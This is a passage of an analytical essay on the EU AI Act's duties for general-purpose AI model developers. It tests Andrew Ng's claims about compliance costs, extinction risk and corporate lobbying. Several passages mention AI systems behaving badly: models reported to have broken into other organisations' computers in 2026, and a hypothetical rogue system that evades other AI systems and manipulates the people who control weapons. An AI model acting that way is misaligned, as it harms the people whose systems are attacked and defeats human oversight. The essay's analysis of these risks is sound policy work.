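In *What Open Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act*, written for the Linux Foundation's European branch, Osborne (2025) took a more favorable view, describing the exemptions as good news for the open-source community.

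### The record since August 2025

Many small firms fine-tune an existing model, which means training it a little more on their own data, rather than train one from scratch. Parliament's draft put extra duties on anyone who specialised a foundation model into a generative system. Hacker had urged lawmakers to presume that firms which only fine-tune fall outside the model rules.

The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 largely granted this. According to BDO's *Navigating the AI Act*, a firm that modifies a model becomes its provider, the Act's word for the responsible developer, if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For a model trained on 15 trillion tokens, reaching that threshold would take training on roughly another 5 trillion. Fine-tuning it on a billion tokens, which is a lot of company data, uses one five-thousandth of that, so hardly any small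 firm will become a provider this way.

The EU then amended the Act in July 2026 through the Digital Omnibus on AI, which gave more relief to developers of applications than to developers of models. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that the deadlines for many high-risk systems moved to 2027 and 2028, and Mayer Brown (2026) attributes the delay to the need for technical standards and other support. The main duties for GPAI models "remain generally unchanged", according to a guide by the law firm CMS (2026). The Commission's online text marks every passage that the Omnibus altered, and it shows no changes to Article 53, which contains the open-source exemption.

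CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* (2026) explains that when a company builds both a model and the product on top of it, the AI Office alone now supervises the product, which should spare the company from dealing with several national authorities. Overall, though, the EU postponed much of the regulation of applications that Ng favours and left the schedule unchanged for the duties on models, which he opposed.

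Only developers' accounts of their spending since August 2025 could properly test the 2023 forecasts. Bertelsmann Stiftung's *Simplifying European AI Regulation* drew on 15 interviews and a workshop with companies, associations and civil society groups, and found significant hurdles in putting the Act into practice. Such a study can show where firms struggle, but not what compliance costs them or how much of the trouble comes from the Act's rules for AI models.

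Some decisions to keep models out of Europe have little to do with the AI Act, although they look like more direct evidence of harm. In July 2024 Meta said it would not release its upcoming multimodal Llama models, which handle images as well as text, in the EU, and blamed unpredictable regulation. A month earlier it had paused plans to train models on Europeans' public Facebook and Instagram posts, at the request of Ireland's data-protection regulator. The AI Act's duties on models would not apply for another year. Meta also released the text-only Llama 3.1 in Europe that July, although the largest version was well above the Act's threshold for systemic risk. Data-protection law is the likelier cause, and it would still apply if the EU repealed all of the AI Act's duties on model developers. Italy's data-protection authority had temporarily blocked ChatGPT in 2023, before the AI Act was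 law.

Developers may also hold back powerful models for safety reasons. An article on the legal site Mondaq suggests that other companies may have to follow Anthropic, which controls access to its Mythos model, and delay general release until they have evaluated their systems. The article says this would probably make AI development less open. If that happens, the upper tier will have a real drawback, but the article is a forecast and does not identify a model that the Act has kept out of Europe.

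Ng's second claim, about countries falling behind, is the hardest to test. Silicon Continent's *Why is the AI Act so hard to kill?* reports that American companies produced 40 large foundation models in 2024, Chinese companies 15 and European ones three, and argues that the Act seems designed to widen the gap. But those models came out before the duties applied. Investors may have stayed away because they expected the rules, but the count is not enough to establish that. Europe was also behind before negotiators agreed on the law. A December 2023 analysis by The Future Society named six companies that had trained models with more than 10^24 operations, and none was European.

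## Whether the dangers were exaggerated and who gains from the rules

Burdens like these are easier to accept if the rules prevent serious harm, but Ng thought the EU's fear of human extinction was needless. In the same November 2023 letter, he repeated an earlier claim that some large companies and non-profits exaggerate the dangers of AI to get rules that shut out open-source rivals. The two claims need separate answers because whether a danger is real doesn't depend on who gains from warnings about it.

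### The one-in-ten-million estimate

In his statement for the Senate forum, Ng showed how he would estimate the chance that AI wipes out humanity within 100 years. He listed the events that would have to happen, guessed a probability for each and multiplied them. One of the world's top systems would have to adopt a goal that involves killing everyone, perhaps after somebody asked it to reduce carbon emissions (less than 0.1%). Other leading systems would have to fail to detect and stop it (less than 1%). The first system would also need a way to kill everyone, such as access to nuclear weapons (less than 1%).

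0.1% × 1% × 1% = 1 in 10 million

Ng calculated that, at that rate, humanity could expect to last about a billion years before AI destroyed it. He called the example hypothetical and admitted to "debatable assumptions", but still believed the risk was vanishingly small.

Multiplying guesses also multiplies their errors. If each of the three steps is ten times more likely than Ng supposed, the combined probability is a thousand times higher, 1 in 10,000 instead of 1 in 10 million. In a population of eight billion, expected deaths per century would rise from 800 to 800,000.

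The calculation also works only if each figure is the chance of a step given that the earlier ones have happened. Ng based his 1% for the other systems on the growing ability of companies and universities to spot AI risks in general. But developers train their leading systems in similar ways, so a fault that turned one against people might well be present in the others. A system that could hide from its rivals would probably also be good at manipulating the people who control weapons.

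| Assumption | A top system goes rogue | Others fail to stop it | It gains the means | Chance per century |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ng's figures | 0.1% | 1% | 1% | 1 in 10,000,000 |
| Every step ten times likelier | 1% | 10% | 10% | 1 in 10,000 |
| Other systems often share the fault | 0.1% | 50% | 1% | 1 in 200,000 |
| They share it, and a system that evades them is better at getting weapons | 0.1% | 50% | 10% | 1 in 20,000 |

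The 50% and 10% figures in the last two rows are no better founded than Ng's. Dependence could also lower the risk, if an early failure made everyone more cautious. But the estimate is too fragile to show that the EU worried needlessly, and it covers only one route to extinction. Ng seems to have recognized this, since he asked Congress to fund government agencies to study such scenarios in detail.

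He supported his 0.1% figure partly by arguing that advanced systems already know that people want them to obey the law and avoid harm. The models that broke into other organisations' computers in 2026 may have had this knowledge too, but it did not prevent the break-ins. The break-ins were still far less serious than an attempt to kill someone.

### What the supporters feared

Most of the case for the model rules holds even if Ng's estimate is right. On 26 November 2023 the AI4People Institute, a European AI ethics group, wrote to the leaders of France, Germany and Italy. Its letter, *Urging the Approval of the EU AI Act* (2023), warns of privacy violations, discrimination, threats to national security and unfair competition, and does not mention extinction. It mainly argues that companies that write their own rules may put profit before safety, and that nobody had explained who would check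 on them. Amnesty International's secretary general, Agnès Callamard, was concerned about surveillance, policing, welfare and border control, according to the Italian news agency ANSA.

The letter to the German government came closer to what Ng had in mind. Its signatories wrote of risks "potentially threatening the safety of millions of people", as Marcus quotes them. But their point about faults that only the developer can repair applies to a dangerous medical answer as much as to a catastrophe. On a panel with Ng that month, Sara Hooker, then head of research at the AI company Cohere, similarly argued that people who worry about bioweapons and people who worry about false answers both need better tools for auditing models (transcript, World Economic Forum, 2023).

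The dates also weaken Ng's account. France proposed duties on general-purpose AI in May 2022. The best-known warning about extinction came a year later, when OpenAI's Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Hinton and more than 350 others signed a one-sentence statement (Goudarzi, 2023). Parliament approved its draft two weeks after that, following months of work. The draft required developers to deal with any harm they could foresee to people's health, safety or basic rights, and also with threats to the environment, to democracy and to the rule of law.

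Ng's complaint has more force against the upper tier, which the negotiators added in the autumn of 2023 for models whose capabilities "may not yet be fully understood". According to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026), the rules now in force require developers of the most advanced models to address four kinds of risk: cybersecurity, harmful manipulation, threats to fundamental rights and loss of human control. Only the last is close to the scenario in Ng's estimate.

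### Hackers and bioweapons

Ng was also fairly relaxed about computer security. He told the Senate forum that if AI makes vulnerabilities easier to find, defenders have the advantage because they can fix them. He gave the example of open-source software, where anyone can search for flaws and programmers patch them quickly, and he expected open-sourcing AI to make it safer too. He acknowledged one realistic danger, which was an attacker with much better AI than its victim, such as a foreign state attacking a regional bank. He wanted defenders to invest in their own AI in response.

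By 2026 that danger extended beyond regional banks. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, an AI company whose engineers know the technology well. Gao (2026) reports in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* that Brando Benifei, one of Parliament's two lead negotiators on the Act, complained that the EU had learned of the break-in from a company's blog post. In November 2026, according to Uuk's summary of their letter, The Future Society and two other non-profits told EU leaders that the latest models, above all Anthropic's Mythos, had acquired dangerous abilities to attack computers. Two members of the European Parliament and Stuart Russell supported the letter. The non-profits were campaigning for stricter enforcement, but the companies themselves had disclosed the break-ins.

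A handful of break-ins is not enough to show whether attackers or defenders have the advantage overall, since attacks that fail because AI found the flaw first rarely make the news. But Ng leaves out the time between finding a flaw and fixing it. Someone has to write the fix and every user has to install it, while an attacker needs only one computer without it. Anthropic's restrictions on access to Mythos could give defenders a head start, but Ng recommended the opposite, open release.

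Ng made a better argument about bioweapons. ChatGPT can tell people how to win an Olympic medal, he wrote, but winning one remains very hard, and most of the biologists he had asked thought the same was true of making a bioweapon. He also suggested that before a poor terrorist group could use AI to create a dangerous organism, rich drug companies would probably be using it to produce many cheap cures, which would serve as a warning. That warning might come too late, since a drug, unlike a weapon, has to be safe as well as effective.

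### What the large companies asked for

In late October 2023 Ng told the Australian Financial Review that some large technology companies were "creating fear of AI leading to human extinction" because they would rather not compete with open source. Business Insider (2023) reported the argument that followed. In his Senate statement he added that non-profits raise money to fight "phantoms" and that individuals earn speaking fees, though he accepted that some of those who spread these fears are sincere. He wrote that large companies wanted licences or burdensome reporting duties that would "pull up the ladder" behind them.

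Events in Washington gave Ng good grounds for suspicion. In May 2023 Altman asked the Senate for an agency that would license "any effort above a certain scale of capabilities", as quoted in Understanding AI's *Congress shouldn't rush into regulating AI*. In *Developing and Deploying AI Responsibly*, Microsoft's president, Smith (2023), supported licences for AI models and wanted developers of highly capable models to run them only on licensed cloud infrastructure. Microsoft is one of the largest sellers of cloud computing, so that rule could have brought it customers. Axios (2023) reported that smaller companies and researchers feared they could not afford to comply with a licensing regime.

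OpenAI was less clearly hostile to open source. In its 2023 essay on governing superintelligence, it argued that open-source projects below "a significant capability threshold" should not need licences or audits. That would have exempted most of the developers Ng was defending, at least until their models reached the threshold.

The same companies took a different position in Brussels. In September 2022 OpenAI sent EU officials a paper arguing that GPT-3, the forerunner of ChatGPT, was not in itself a high-risk system. Perrigo (2023) revealed the paper in *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation*. Microsoft and Google had already argued that the strictest duties should fall on companies that put AI to high-risk uses, rather than on those that build general-purpose systems.

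Corporate Europe Observatory's *Byte by byte* (2023) follows the lobbying up to the breakdown of talks in November. The group campaigns against corporate influence, but it relied heavily on documents obtained through freedom of information requests. In March 2023 Microsoft asked the Commission for rules on "the risk of the applications and not on the technology", which is almost exactly what Ng told the Senate nine months later. On 13 October Microsoft asked the negotiators to cover only the most capable models. A few days later Google wanted them to reject the tier for advanced models altogether, and compared the tier to studying how a car is built instead of crash-testing it. Meta sent governments 134 pages of suggested wording. Of the 97 meetings on AI that senior Commission officials held in 2023, 84 were with companies and trade associations.

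If these companies had wanted the Act to shut out open-source rivals, they would be expected to have asked for heavy duties on everyone who trains a model. Google asked for the opposite, and Microsoft's proposal would have exempted small developers. Ng suggested in his panel discussion that some European proposals resembled the American ones he disliked, but the Google director beside him, Pilar Manchón, agreed completely with him that rules should target applications and not the technology. Ng's theory about the companies' motives therefore fits the American debate much better than the European one. The simplest explanation for the difference is that Congress was discussing general ideas, while the EU was about to pass a law that would bind these companies.

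In a statement published with its letter, *The AI Act and the defense of the public good* (2023), the AI4People institute, which supported the Act, accused the three governments of representing "non-European interests". Jascha Bareis, in Verfassungsblog's *BigTech's Efforts to Derail the AI Act* (2023), argued, like the small firms' alliance, that sparing the largest developers would push costs onto their customers. Callamard called innovation versus regulation a "false dichotomy" that technology companies had promoted for years.

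The documents support the charge that large American companies wanted weaker rules, but they do not show that the three governments were acting for them. Aleph Alpha and Mistral had their own reasons to oppose the rules, and Bareis stretched the term "BigTech" by applying it to them. Mistral had 18 employees, though it also had a well-connected adviser in Cédric O, a former French digital minister, who wrote that the rules would in effect prohibit European language models. Eric Schmidt, the American former head of Google, was a major investor in Mistral. Callamard had a point, since the small firms' own alliance wanted rules for the largest models, but volunteers had good reason to object to Parliament's draft.

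Corporate Europe Observatory, like Ng, thought that talk of extinction was useful to large technology companies, but for a different reason. Ng expected the fear to produce strict rules that small rivals could not meet. The group thought it helped the companies meet politicians and offer voluntary promises about the distant future, while distracting attention from present harms. The companies' requests in Brussels fit the group's explanation better.

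Motives are a poor guide to whether a danger is real. Critics could question Ng's motives too, since he invests in start-ups that benefit from cheap models. But those start-ups build applications, which he wanted governments to regulate.

### Who signed the Code of Practice

The companies had to take a public position again when the Code of Practice appeared in July 2025. Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI agreed to follow it. Meta refused, saying that Europe was "heading down the wrong path on AI". *How to Comply With the EU's AI Act*, an article in The Batch, saw a "potential for regulatory capture" in the three companies' commitments, meaning that the regulator could come to serve the companies it oversees. The article did not explain how this might happen.

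If Ng is right, the leading companies should push for a demanding code, and smaller or more open developers should stay away. Meta's refusal to sign seems to fit only partly. Meta was the best-known American publisher of open-weight models, but it is also one of the richest companies in the world, so compliance costs could not keep it out of the market.

The list of signatories fits the theory badly. Some 26 companies signed at the start, according to Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025). By September 2026, the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* page listed 21 full signatories. They included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft and OpenAI, but also small European developers such as Pleias and Black Forest Labs. Mistral and Aleph Alpha signed too, although they had lobbied against model rules in 2023. Elon Musk's xAI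 accepted only the chapter on safety and security. Meta and the Chinese developers were still absent.

The largest companies did not push for a demanding code either. *Coded for Privileged Access*, an investigation by Corporate Europe Observatory and the German group LobbyControl, concluded that large technology companies had succeeded in weakening the Code. It quotes a confidential paper in which Meta attacked the second draft as "regulatory overreach". In July 2025 the heads of 44 leading European companies also asked the Commission to postpone the model rules for two years.

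A more ordinary explanation accounts for most of the signatories. Developers must obey the Act whether or not they sign, but the Commission promises signatories less paperwork and more legal certainty. Any company that wants to sell a model in Europe therefore has a reason to sign, whatever its size or its opinion of the law. In January 2026 OpenAI (2026) presented itself as the first American developer to have signed, just after calling for continued "regulatory simplification".

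Regulatory capture could still happen less visibly. The signatories have a taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, that discusses how to apply the Code consistently. It gives them a regular chance to influence how the regulator interprets the rules, and developers outside the Code may not have that chance. The signatories could use it to soften the duties on their own most powerful models, as Corporate Europe Observatory would expect. Using it against small open-source developers, which is what Ng feared, would be harder because the safety chapter does not apply to them and the Act exempts them from most of the documentation.
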